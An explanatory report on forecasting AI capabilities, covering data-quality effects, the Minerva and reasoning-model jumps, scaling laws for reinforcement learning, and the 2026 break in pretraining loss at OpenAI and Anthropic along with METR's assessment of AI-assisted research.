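Patel and Han doubt that data matters as much for large models as for small ones. Small models have little capacity to spare for poor text, while large ones can absorb it and still learn from the useful parts, as Mohri and colleagues found. Strict filtering would also force a frontier developer to repeat the remaining text dozens of times. This problem is worse for the frontier models that developers train on far more text than Chinchilla's rule recommends, in some cases up to 100 times as much. Patel and Han's small runs also missed much of the value of model changes that keep larger runs stable or save memory. They did not test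 synthetic data.

The choice of tests may also have inflated the 12-fold figure. Most of the benchmarks were multiple-choice, and developers have often tuned recent filters to such tests. In the study of benchmark-targeted filtering, the filter that did best on the ten benchmarks it targeted did worse than a general-purpose filter on other tasks. Some of the gain from newer data may therefore be specific to the benchmarks.

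A developer choosing between corpora needs to know only which one is better. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, tested whether small training runs can predict this. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 corpora. In about 80% of the 300 possible pairs, the corpus with the better benchmark scores at 150 million parameters was also better at 1 billion. Eight methods of extrapolating from several sizes did no better for the same compute.

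The success rate depended on the task. ARC-Easy was predictable from very small runs, HellaSwag needed far more compute, and BoolQ was close to unpredictable. Magnusson and colleagues also measured the probability of the correct answer instead of accuracy, and for several benchmarks they got more than 80% of pairs right this way with 0.01% of the large model's compute.

This is encouraging for choosing data but less so for forecasting. Going from 150 million to 1 billion parameters is only about a 44-fold increase in compute, and the rankings can change over a larger increase, as the filtering results show. A developer can also choose the right corpus and still misjudge how much it will improve the large model.

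### How an average hides a jump in one field

Unlike most other parts of a recipe, data can improve one subject far more than another. The study of benchmark-targeted filtering shows this clearly, because its models had the same architecture, size and amount of training. The table compares two of its 7-billion-parameter models when the filter favoured text similar to a single benchmark.

| Benchmark that the filter targeted | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag | MMLU | TriviaQA | Average of all ten |
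|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 81.1 | 58.4 | 48.1 | 25.7 | 58.1 |
| TriviaQA | 76.6 | 50.4 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 58.7 |

The averages differ by 0.6 points, but the score on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, nearly doubles. A developer who tracked only the average would conclude that changing the data had made almost no difference.

Even a filter aimed at all ten benchmarks together helped some more than others. Its gain over unfiltered text averaged 4.7, but was 1.8 on WinoGrande, which tests pronoun interpretation, and 10.4 on ARC-Easy.

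The spread can be even wider for a recipe built for one purpose. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), the company Magic reports on its own recipe for coding and automated AI research. Magic measured loss per byte of text, which removes the effect of different tokenizers, and calculated how many times less compute its recipe needs to match three open-weight base models.

| Test text | Gain over DeepSeek V4 Pro | Gain over Kimi K2 | Gain over Nemotron 3 Ultra |
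|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on mathematics problems | 127 | 58 | 15 |
| Computer science papers | 120 | 108 | 69 |
| Private code | 48 | 31 | 47 |
| Engineering papers | 48 | 49 | 38 |
| Physics papers | 29 | 29 | 24 |
| Mathematics papers | 21 | 16 | 22 |

The gain over DeepSeek V4 Pro is 45 on research papers as a whole, but it ranges from 21 in mathematics to 120 in computer science. Magic assembled the test sets itself, and it changed the architecture, optimizer and objective as well as the data, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of data. Magic's choice of text is still a likely reason for the differences between subjects. It deliberately gives less priority to local news, sport and facts about notable people.

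Fairly small differences in loss can produce large differences in these multipliers. Magic's largest run had a loss about 8% lower than DeepSeek V4 Pro's on computer science papers and 3% lower on mathematics papers.

An overall loss figure can hide such a jump almost completely. Suppose a test set covers 100 fields equally, and every field has a floor of 1.50, a reducible loss of 0.50 and a scaling exponent of 0.1. A new corpus brings a gain of 100 in virology and 3 in each of the other 99 fields. The loss falls to 1.82 in virology and 1.95 in the others. But the average loss is less than 0.1% lower than if virology had also gained only 3, a difference smaller than the 0.2% error in Marin's loss forecast. From the average loss, the developer would calculate an overall gain of 3.1.

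A safety decision based on the average gain of 3.1 would underestimate the new model's gain in virology, though whether the model could help someone do dangerous work in that field also depends on how loss translates into capability. An automated search for better data could cause this larger gain without anyone intending it. The average can also be far too high for a field, for example when a developer removes hazardous text from the training data.

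Fields improve at different rates as compute grows, so measuring each one once at small scale isn't enough. For *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) trained 255 models with between 10^18 and 10^20 FLOP and tracked the gaps between subjects in MMLU. On one corpus, the gap in loss between the humanities and science shrank from 29% to less than 5% as compute grew. A developer therefore needs to fit a separate scaling law for each field that matters to safety, using text from that field, and refit it when the corpus changes. Magic fits such curves for 167 domains, which shows that the approach is practical, but the curves can reveal a jump only in a field that someone has thought to test.

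## Minerva and the reasoning models: forecasts overtaken by new methods

AI progress in mathematics has exceeded forecasts twice, even though forecasters were watching it closely. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group opened the contest that also produced the MMLU forecasts Chinchilla exceeded. Professional forecasters competed for prizes by predicting the best score on each of four benchmarks at the end of June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. One benchmark was MATH, a set of high-school competition problems on which the best model then scored 6.9%. The combined forecast was 12.7% for June 2022 and about 52% for June 2025. On 30 June 2022, the first of the forecast dates, Google announced Minerva, which scored 50.3%.

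That result was far out in the tail of the forecasters' distribution. The contest website's limit on how wide a distribution they could enter explains little of the error. Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, faced no such limit when it predicted the best MATH score for 2026, and it gave only about a one-in-four chance of a score above 50.3%. However, forecasters overestimated progress on classifying deliberately misleading images.

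### How Minerva reached 50%

Google started from PaLM, a language model it had already trained, and changed the data, the prompt and the method for choosing an answer. The table shows how the score rose.

| Model | Extra mathematical training | Answers sampled per problem | MATH score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM, 540 billion parameters | No | 1 | 8.8 |
| Minerva, 62 billion | Yes | 1 | 27.6 |
| Minerva, 540 billion | Yes | 1 | 33.6 |
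| Minerva, 62 billion | Yes | 256 | 43.4 |
| Minerva, 540 billion | Yes | 64 | 50.3 |

The new data consisted of scientific papers and web pages that kept their mathematical notation, which ordinary text cleaning often removes. The largest model was trained on 26 billion tokens of this data, about 3% as much text as PaLM's original training used, and its score nearly quadrupled. The prompt contained four problems with worked solutions, which led the model to write out its reasoning before answering. The table doesn't isolate the effect of the prompt.

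For the last step, Google sampled many solutions to each problem and took the most common final answer. Voting helps because correct solutions reach the same answer while mistakes tend to differ, but it doesn't help when the most common answer is wrong. If a model gets a problem right 34% of the time and gives its most common wrong answer 10% of the time, 64 attempts will contain about 22 correct answers and about six copies of that wrong one.

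The smaller Minerva with voting beat the larger one without it, although the larger one was trained with about eight times as much compute. On this test, voting therefore had a compute-equivalent gain of more than 8. That figure is somewhat inflated because the larger model had seen less of the mathematical text. Voting also shifts compute from training to use, when the model has to write 256 solutions instead of one.

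An extrapolation over model size couldn't have accounted for these new methods. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" (2021) calculated that a model would need about 10^35 parameters to score 40% on MATH if the existing trend continued, but Minerva passed 40% with 62 billion.

### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. The full o1 scored about 95% on MATH, while the contest forecasts had suggested a score of about 80% by 2028. OpenAI published little about o1's training, but in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described how it trained R1, a comparable model.

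The core of the method is a loop. The model writes a group of attempts at one problem, and a program checks each final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each attempt then gets a score relative to its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The training step makes the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those in attempts with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Small models are therefore a poor guide to how much this stage will improve larger ones, since a model that never solves a problem can't start to improve on it,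 while a slightly better model may improve quickly.

In DeepSeek's first experiment, this loop alone raised a base model's score on the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics competition for school students, from 15.6% to 71.0%. The model's answers also grew much longer during training, without any instruction to write more. Longer reasoning lets a model try an approach, find a mistake and start again.

Developers can also improve a model's capabilities after training by letting it reason for longer or sample more answers. An early version of o3, OpenAI's next reasoning model, scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, within the test's cost limit, and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. GPT-4o had scored 5%. A forecast of a reasoning model's score is therefore incomplete unless it includes how much compute the model may use to answer.

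Pretraining loss does not capture either improvement. It is measured on the base model, before any reinforcement learning, and without letting the model reason between tokens. OpenAI acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning does not reduce a model's perplexity, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

### Equal loss, unequal capability

The scores Lorica cites, 127 for GPT-4o and 149 for o3, come from Anthropic's own capability index. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* explains that this index includes internal benchmarks, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the public ECI. Still, the two indexes agree closely on the models below. The losses are OpenAI's, as given in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on Kaplan's post. The last column comes from Epoch AI.

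| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |

A forecaster who knew only the losses would have ranked GPT-4.5 first and expected almost no difference between the other three. The improvement in loss from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 came with a gain of 10 points on Anthropic's index. At that rate, a gain of 22 points would have required a loss of about 0.84. In a fit by Cotra and Denain, OpenAI's loss fell by only 0.022 a year until early 2026, when it began to fall about seven times faster. Reaching 0.84 at the earlier pace would have taken nearly three years. This is a crude conversion based on two models, but it gives an idea of how much improvement the loss did not reflect.

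Reinforcement learning may not account for all 22 points, because OpenAI released o3 eleven months after GPT-4o and could have improved other parts of post-training in between. Anthropic's models show a smaller gap over a shorter time. According to oaoage, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

DeepSeek provides a closer comparison, since it built V3 and R1 on the same base model and released them less than a month apart. V3 had an ECI score of 133.1, and R1 had a score of 139.7. The additional training for R1 took about a twentieth of the computing time used to train V3. V3 had learned from the outputs of an early R1 model, so the difference in scores probably understates the effect of the additional training.

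Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) concludes from the loss figures that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. It notes that the figures may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. That could hide some pretraining progress between those two models, but it wouldn't affect the comparison of GPT-4o with o3.

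### Post-training gains in units of compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues had already tried to estimate the size of such gains in their 2023 survey. They sorted improvements made after pretraining into five kinds: tool use, prompting, scaffolding (software that runs a model through a task in steps), choosing among several solutions, and generating new training data. Many of the compute-equivalent gains they found were above 5, and some were above 20.

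These estimates came from published results, not new experiments, and each applies to a particular task. A 20-fold gain from tool use on arithmetic is little guide to the gain on chemistry. Forecasters also can't simply multiply the estimates together, for the same reason they can't multiply gains from separate changes to pretraining. Still, a developer who forecast a model's score in 2023 from pretraining compute alone could have been wrong by a factor of roughly 5 to 20 in effective compute on some tasks, before anyone had released a reasoning model.

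Scaffolding still made a large difference in 2025. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. With a simple scaffold that provided two command shells and a file editor, the model solved about 33% of the problems. The best public scaffold known to use the same model solved 62.2%.

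### The break in 2024

Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. A forecaster who started from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of 130 in June 2024 and added 6 points a year would have predicted about 137 for August 2025. GPT-5, which OpenAI released that month, scores 150. The 13-point error equals more than two years of progress at the old rate.

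Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted later results. Three of the measures had accelerated: the ECI, METR's time horizon (the human working time of tasks that a model completes half the time), and an index of mathematics benchmarks. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models, described all three best. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the exact size of the change is uncertain.

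The fourth measure came from WeirdML, which tests models on unusual machine-learning problems and allows only five attempts to submit working code. It showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The other three measures are concentrated in mathematics and programming, where a program can check answers and supply rewards. Models may have improved less on tasks without such checks. This matters for safety forecasts because some dangerous capabilities are easier to check automatically than others. A program can check whether a cyberattack gained access to a computer, but not whether a plan for work in a biology laboratory would succeed.

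Estimates of when the break happened also depend on the method. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that the growth rate of ECI increased by 90% in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models, and that the growth rate of METR's time horizon increased by 40% in October 2024. The April date may be early because the analysis fitted a line that can change slope but not jump, and such a line has to start bending before a sudden rise.

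nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), argues that only OpenAI accelerated in 2024, and that its lead made the whole frontier appear to accelerate. Anthropic's models show no break that year but sped up about twofold in late 2025, which could be the same change arriving later. Epoch AI's scores support the first part of this. From Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, Anthropic's best score rose by about 13.5 points a year with no obvious change of pace in 2024.

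It is harder to tell whether Anthropic's later acceleration had the same cause, partly because its size is so uncertain. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports Anthropic's own estimates that growth rose by a factor of 1.86 if the break is placed at Opus 4.5, or 4.28 if it is placed one model later, at Opus 4.6.

After a break in the trend, a new straight line can fit progress well for some time. Starting from o1-mini in September 2024 and adding 14 points a year gives about 161 for June 2026, and the best model that month, Claude Fable 5, scored 162.5. Epoch AI calculated the rate from the same scores, so this isn't a true forecast, but progress was steady enough that a line fitted partway through would have predicted later scores reasonably well.

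### Scaling laws for reinforcement learning

A developer would prefer to predict the effect of reinforcement learning from small runs, as it does for pretraining. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) looked for such a law in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, using more than 400,000 hours of processor time. They fitted the pass rate R on held-out problems with an S-shaped curve:

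R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

Here C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning and R0 is the pass rate before it starts. A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches. M is the compute at which the pass rate has risen halfway from R0 to A, and B controls how steeply the curve rises.

In reinforcement learning, the ceiling on performance depends on the training recipe, whereas the floor of the pretraining loss comes largely from the randomness of the text. Khatri and colleagues found that computing the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Many other choices, such as how to normalise the advantages, mainly changed how quickly the model approached its ceiling.

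An invented example shows why this can mislead a developer. Two recipes start at a pass rate of 20% and have B equal to 1. The first has a ceiling of 50% and reaches half its gain after 1,000 processor-hours. The second has a ceiling of 70% but needs 4,000 processor-hours to reach half its gain.

| Processor-hours | Pass rate, lower ceiling (%) | Pass rate, higher ceiling (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 35 | 30 |
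| 10,000 | 47 | 56 |
| 100,000 | 50 | 68 |

A developer who compares the recipes at 1,000 hours will choose the wrong one, but can choose correctly by fitting the curve over a long enough range. Khatri and colleagues showed that this works for a stable recipe. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours of a run on an 8-billion-parameter model and used it to accurately predict the pass rate up to 100,000 hours.

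That forecast covers only a doubling of compute, within a run that had already begun, on problems from the same collection as the training problems. It shows that gains from reinforcement learning can follow a regular trend, but it doesn't let a developer predict, before pretraining a model, what reinforcement learning will add to it.

The hinting method of van Adrichem and colleagues comes closer to predicting the finished model. Besides the Delphi base models, they tested four families of post-trained models, three from the Qwen series and one from Gemma, each with five or six sizes. They made the problems easier by showing the model either the start of a worked solution or a solution with some words hidden, then averaged the forecasts from the two kinds of hint. On GSM8K, AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert-written questions, the median error was 4.3 percentage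 points, compared with 21 for a standard fit.

This law applies to model size, though, with post-training roughly constant within each model family. It can't predict the effect of more reinforcement learning, or of a new kind of reinforcement learning. Van Adrichem and colleagues mention scaling reinforcement learning only as a possible later use.

The recipe is also harder to keep constant at this stage. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report. Each environment combines tasks with a way of rewarding the model. Adding a batch of environments for a new subject changes the recipe much as a new pretraining corpus does, and can raise performance on that subject far more than average performance.

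### Forecasting from the calendar

Outsiders rarely know how a company trains its models, so they forecast from simpler quantities. Pimpale and colleagues compared six ways of doing this on 38 models and six general benchmarks. Each method started from either pretraining compute or release date, and predicted the benchmark score either directly or through an intermediate measure of general ability. That measure was either the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers, or a single score that summarises a model's results on other benchmarks. They fitted each method to older models and tested it on the best of the newer ones. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) in percentage points.

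| Intermediate measure | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Summary of other benchmarks | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date gave the best forecasts because it is a proxy for everything that improves with time, including training methods that a compute figure leaves out. But a date-based forecast assumes that methods will keep improving at their past average rate. If AI systems speed up the search for better methods, the forecast will be too low, even if the old data was accurate.

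Pimpale and colleagues then used release date and Elo to predict scores on SWE-bench Verified for January 2026. They forecast 54% for models with a simple scaffold and 87% with the best available one, and warned that both might be too low because the method ignored the extra compute that new models use when answering. In November 2025, Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, and the model scored about 74% with a minimal scaffold that could only run commands. The comparison is rough because these scaffolds differ from those in the study, but the best-scaffold forecast was about six points too high and the simple-scaffold forecast about 20 points too low. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning had built into the models much of the planning and checking that elaborate scaffolds used to supply.

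### What forecasters could have known

The contest closed before the influential papers on step-by-step prompting and on voting came out in January and March 2022, so the forecasters who missed Minerva could not have used them. They were also unlucky with the timing, because the June 2022 forecast would have looked much better if Google had announced Minerva a day later. The forecasts for later years would still have been too low.

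But some evidence that scores could rise quickly was already available. The 2021 paper that introduced MATH had reported that extra training on mathematics let a model with 0.1 billion parameters match one 130 times larger. Scores on new benchmarks had also jumped before. On LAMBADA, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its introduction. Few people had yet tried to do well on MATH, so a low score was weak evidence that it would stay low. A forecaster could have assigned much more probability to a score of 50% without guessing how anyone would reach it.

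The reasoning models were similar in this respect. Reinforcement learning, step-by-step reasoning and choosing among several answers were all public by 2023, as was the survey by Davidson, Denain and colleagues. Outsiders couldn't have known which combination would work, when a company would release it, or how large the gain would be. It reached about 14 points on a capability index within a few months. OpenAI could measure the gain once it had a working method and a base model to test it on.

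Even a developer that knows its training recipe perfectly can't forecast a model's full capability before pretraining, because people can apply methods discovered later to the same weights. DeepSeek's base model gained several points on the ECI within a month through additional training that cost little compared with the original run. A safety decision made before pretraining therefore has to allow for methods that developers, or AI systems working for them, will find during the model's lifetime. Developers can use past gains to estimate how large that allowance should be, but future gains could be larger.

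## The 2026 break in pretraining loss at OpenAI and Anthropic's curve

OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later, then began to fall quickly in 2026. Outsiders learned this on 22 November 2026, when Pachocki published the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5. He wrote that competitors can see more clearly from these numbers where OpenAI stands, but that the industry's need for shared safety measures matters more. He wants to base those measures partly on loss.

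### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI's chart uses the company's own held-out code and ends with GPT-6.2 Astra and an internal model it had not released. The table lists the levels Pachocki singles out and the capabilities he connects with them, as reported in the German news article *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (KIberblick, 2026). The perplexities are calculated from the losses.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Capabilities at this level |
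|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation, as in the first ChatGPT |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | Usable step-by-step reasoning, the starting point for reasoning models |
| Recent models | below 0.8 | below 2.2 | Large advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A newer model | about 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Further major capabilities, not yet known |

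Two days later, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham published METR's analysis. They left out the internal model and fitted two connected straight lines to the other losses. The fitted loss falls by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast.

The direction of the change is clearer than its size. METR puts the ratio between about 4 and 10, depending on how it fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news article. The range is wide partly because the earlier points don't lie close to a line. The loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which came out at most 15 months apart, and then stayed near 0.90 until GPT-5.2, except in the larger GPT-4.5 (0.876). The slope of 0.022 averages the steep drop and the long flat stretch. Without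 GPT-3.5, the old line would be flatter and the ratio higher.

Loss also fell unevenly in 2026. Don't Worry About the Vase dates the renewed improvement to GPT-5.3 but notes that GPT-5.5 scores about the same as GPT-4.5. Most of the drop therefore came from the few models after GPT-5.5, which largely determine the new slope.

### How much effective compute the fall represents

Larger training runs and better recipes both lower the loss by raising effective compute. The scaling law gives a rough estimate of how much effective compute had to grow for the loss to fall from 0.90 to 0.76, but the estimate depends heavily on the loss floor, which nobody knows for this code. The table uses several invented floors and two scaling exponents, 0.1 and the 0.154 from earlier research.

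| Assumed floor | Reducible loss, before and after | Growth needed, exponent 0.1 | Growth needed, exponent 0.154 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 to 0.76 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.3 | 0.60 to 0.46 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 to 0.26 | 74 | 16 |
| 0.6 | 0.30 to 0.16 | 540 | 59 |

Pachocki lists the unknown floor among the weaknesses of loss as a measure, because close to the floor a small improvement can correspond to a large leap. If the floor is 0.3, ordinary progress could explain the fall. Epoch AI's best guess is that better methods save a factor of ten in compute each year (though this includes post-training), and OpenAI could also have used more chips. It would then be odd that the curve was flat in the years before 2026. If the floor is 0.6 and the exponent is the lower one, OpenAI would have needed a 540-fold increase in about a year, which would point to a very large improvement in the recipe.

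### Compute, research and AI assistance

OpenAI's chart plots loss against dates, so Raschka would like to see the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. If the new points lay on the extension of the old loss curve, compute would explain the whole break.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, proposes a mixture of compute and research. By this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. It then solved the problem, applied two years of ordinary human research at once, and moved to larger runs with computing power it had been unable to use. The evidence is mostly a matter of timing. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition together, and gw dates it to about March 2026, close to METR's break. By gw's estimate, five or six months passed between Spud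 and GPT-6.2, enough time for another very large run, which outsiders usually put at three or four months.

gw doesn't claim that this is definitely what happened, only that it is the null hypothesis and that METR was wrong to leave it out. It does fit the long flat stretch, which most other explanations leave unexplained. It also makes the ratio of seven less impressive. From GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 in late 2026, the loss fell by an average of about 0.04 a year, nearly twice METR's earlier slope. If OpenAI was catching up, part of the fast decline in 2026 belongs to the years when it was stuck.

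A third possibility is that AI systems sped up the research. Some pretraining work suits them well. Patel and Han report that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, said many past improvements in training data look like things an automated researcher could find by training small models on different data and comparing the results. But most of the research behind a model released in early 2026 must have been done in 2025 or earlier, when AI assistance was weaker. There is little public evidence that this explains OpenAI's loss. The best evidence that AI has sped up a company's progress comes from Anthropic.

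These explanations can all be partly true, but they imply different futures. Gains from a backlog of research or from unused computing power end when the supply runs out, while help from AI systems would probably grow as the systems improve.

### Could the break be a measurement artefact?

According to Don't Worry About the Vase, the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI measured it, and OpenAI acknowledges that its held-out set is small. A small set makes each loss figure less certain, but it affects comparisons between models less, because an unusually easy or hard file affects all of them similarly. So chance alone is unlikely to produce a steady fall of 0.14 across several models.

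A change of tokenizer could distort the trend more. OpenAI switched to a tokenizer with a larger vocabulary between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published figures may not correct for this. A larger vocabulary usually means fewer tokens and a higher loss per token. If the new tokenizer produced 5% fewer tokens on this code, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would be equivalent to 0.86 with the old one. There would then have been a real improvement during the apparent standstill after GPT-4, and the later acceleration would be smaller than it looks.

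But that change came in 2024, so it can't have caused a fall in 2026. A tokenizer change could explain the later fall on its own only if OpenAI had switched again, to a tokenizer that cut the code into about 18% more tokens. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) also points out that the measure becomes ambiguous if a company trains for an objective other than predicting the next token.

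A more plausible doubt is that the break is real but specific to code, since OpenAI measured the loss only on code. Raschka mentions deciding how much code to put in the training mix as typical pretraining work. If OpenAI gave its 2026 models more or better code, their loss on this test would fall faster than their loss on history or biology. Magic's results also differed between subjects.

There are two reasons to doubt that an artefact explains the whole break. The models with the lowest losses also solved open mathematical problems, and Anthropic's loss, measured on different text, also seems to have fallen faster in 2026. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts Ord's explanation too.

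In its 24 November analysis, METR discusses what further data would help interpret the break, and Cotra has said she hopes other companies will publish their losses. OpenAI could release the training compute behind each point. It could also release losses per byte, which would settle the doubt about tokenizers, and losses on several kinds of text, which would show whether the break extends beyond code. To tell human from AI contributions, an outsider would also need records of how OpenAI found its improvements.

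### Why capability indexes show no matching break

METR reports that neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor its own index, the MCI, shows a break in early 2026. Capability scores might be expected to speed up if base models began to improve several times faster at that time. METR introduced the MCI in its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

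On 5 December, three of the researchers behind that update suggested an explanation in a short note. They think models also differ in how well they use many output tokens, for example to reason through a problem before answering. Progress in this skill can raise benchmark scores while the base model's loss barely moves. The balance between this skill and the quality of the base model has changed over time in OpenAI's models, and both indexes let models use output tokens flexibly. The indexes could therefore have risen steadily while the main source of improvement changed. METR describes the pieces on its *Notes* page as rough updates and speculation, and Techkoll reports that this one doesn't necessarily represent the view of METR as a whole.

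The hypothesis explains 2024 and 2025 well, when OpenAI's loss did not fall and its reasoning models improved rapidly. It explains 2026 less well. GPT-4.5 had a loss 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's and an ECI score about nine points higher. At that rate, a fall of 0.156 a year would add nearly 50 points a year, while the best ECI score has been rising by about 14. The conversion is crude, since OpenAI may also have improved GPT-4.5's post-training. But even if only a third of the nine points came from the lower loss, the fall in loss would still add about 16 points a year. For the best ECI score to keep rising at its old pace, progress in using output tokens would have had to stop just as pretraining loss began to fall again.

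Other explanations could account for the gap. Lower loss on code may raise a broad index less than the jump from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 suggests. Many benchmark scores are also close to their maximum, and the full title of the METR update adds that capabilities relevant to AI research "are getting harder to measure". Index points have no natural size, so equal drops in loss needn't produce equal gains in score. Finally, only a few models have appeared since the break, and a change in slope takes several data points to show up in a noisy series.

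The disagreement between the measures is itself a problem for safety forecasts, because a developer following the ECI would have seen nothing unusual in 2026, while one following the loss would have seen the fastest improvement in years.

### Anthropic's curve and METR's assessment

Kaplan responded to Pachocki on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's pretraining loss over time and its ECI trend. METR then added a comparison to its analysis of OpenAI. Anthropic's loss also appears to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less distinct than OpenAI's. According to Techkoll, METR thinks part of the difference may come from earlier years, when OpenAI's loss was fairly flat and Anthropic's kept falling. This fits gw's account, since a company that never fell behind in pretraining would have less to catch up on. The two companies measured loss on different data, so their levels and slopes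 can't be compared directly.

Kaplan also writes that large-scale reinforcement learning brought big gains in capability with almost no change in loss, as it did at OpenAI.

METR had already studied Anthropic's progress using internal data, in an assessment published on 5 November and summarised in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). A small team spent 11 weeks reviewing data on released and unreleased models, training compute and staffing, along with employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their earlier pace. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the earlier period as March 2024 to October 2025 and an interval of about 1.3 to 3 for the speed-up.

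The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the treatment of the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance but thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. METR also says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted has several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to combine it.

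Other evidence points to substantial help from AI. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. Thomas Kwa argues in a July METR note that, under standard economic assumptions, this means coding agents alone have more than doubled individual researchers' productivity. But a researcher who works twice as fast doesn't necessarily make twice as much progress, because experiments still need chips.

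Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes the assessment as evidence against the most extreme view of this bottleneck, that extra research labour barely helps unless compute also grows faster. He still considers milder bottlenecks very plausible. The assessment also can't show how much progress would slow if training runs stopped growing, because some of the new methods may help only at larger sizes.

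### Did reasoning models reach Anthropic late?

The gains from reasoning models may simply have reached Anthropic late, as nostalgebraist suggests, and that would explain its acceleration without any help from AI. If AI assistance had caused a second acceleration across the industry, the frontier should now be moving about four times as fast as before 2024, but each company's pace has doubled only once, OpenAI's in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because they weren't good enough then, so nostalgebraist asks why anyone should credit them with Anthropic's.

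The argument is strongest for the start of Anthropic's break, where METR suspects causes other than AI. The loss curves make it less convincing for what followed. Reinforcement learning hardly affects pretraining loss, so a delayed gain from it would raise Anthropic's capability scores without changing the loss trend. If Anthropic's loss did fall faster in 2026, its pretraining also improved. Larger runs or better human research could explain that improvement without AI assistance, and METR considers the change in Anthropic's loss fairly weak.

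dprkay (2026) raises another objection, about the shape of the curve. *dprkay's Shortform* redraws METR's chart of Anthropic's scores in several ways, such as with public models only or without trend lines. dprkay had expected a substantial jump when Anthropic moved to Mythos, a larger model class than Opus, followed by a moderate acceleration from using Mythos internally. METR had argued against a jump alone, but a jump combined with a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fits the data quite well. dprkay also expects it to take fairly long for a newly available model to affect later ones.

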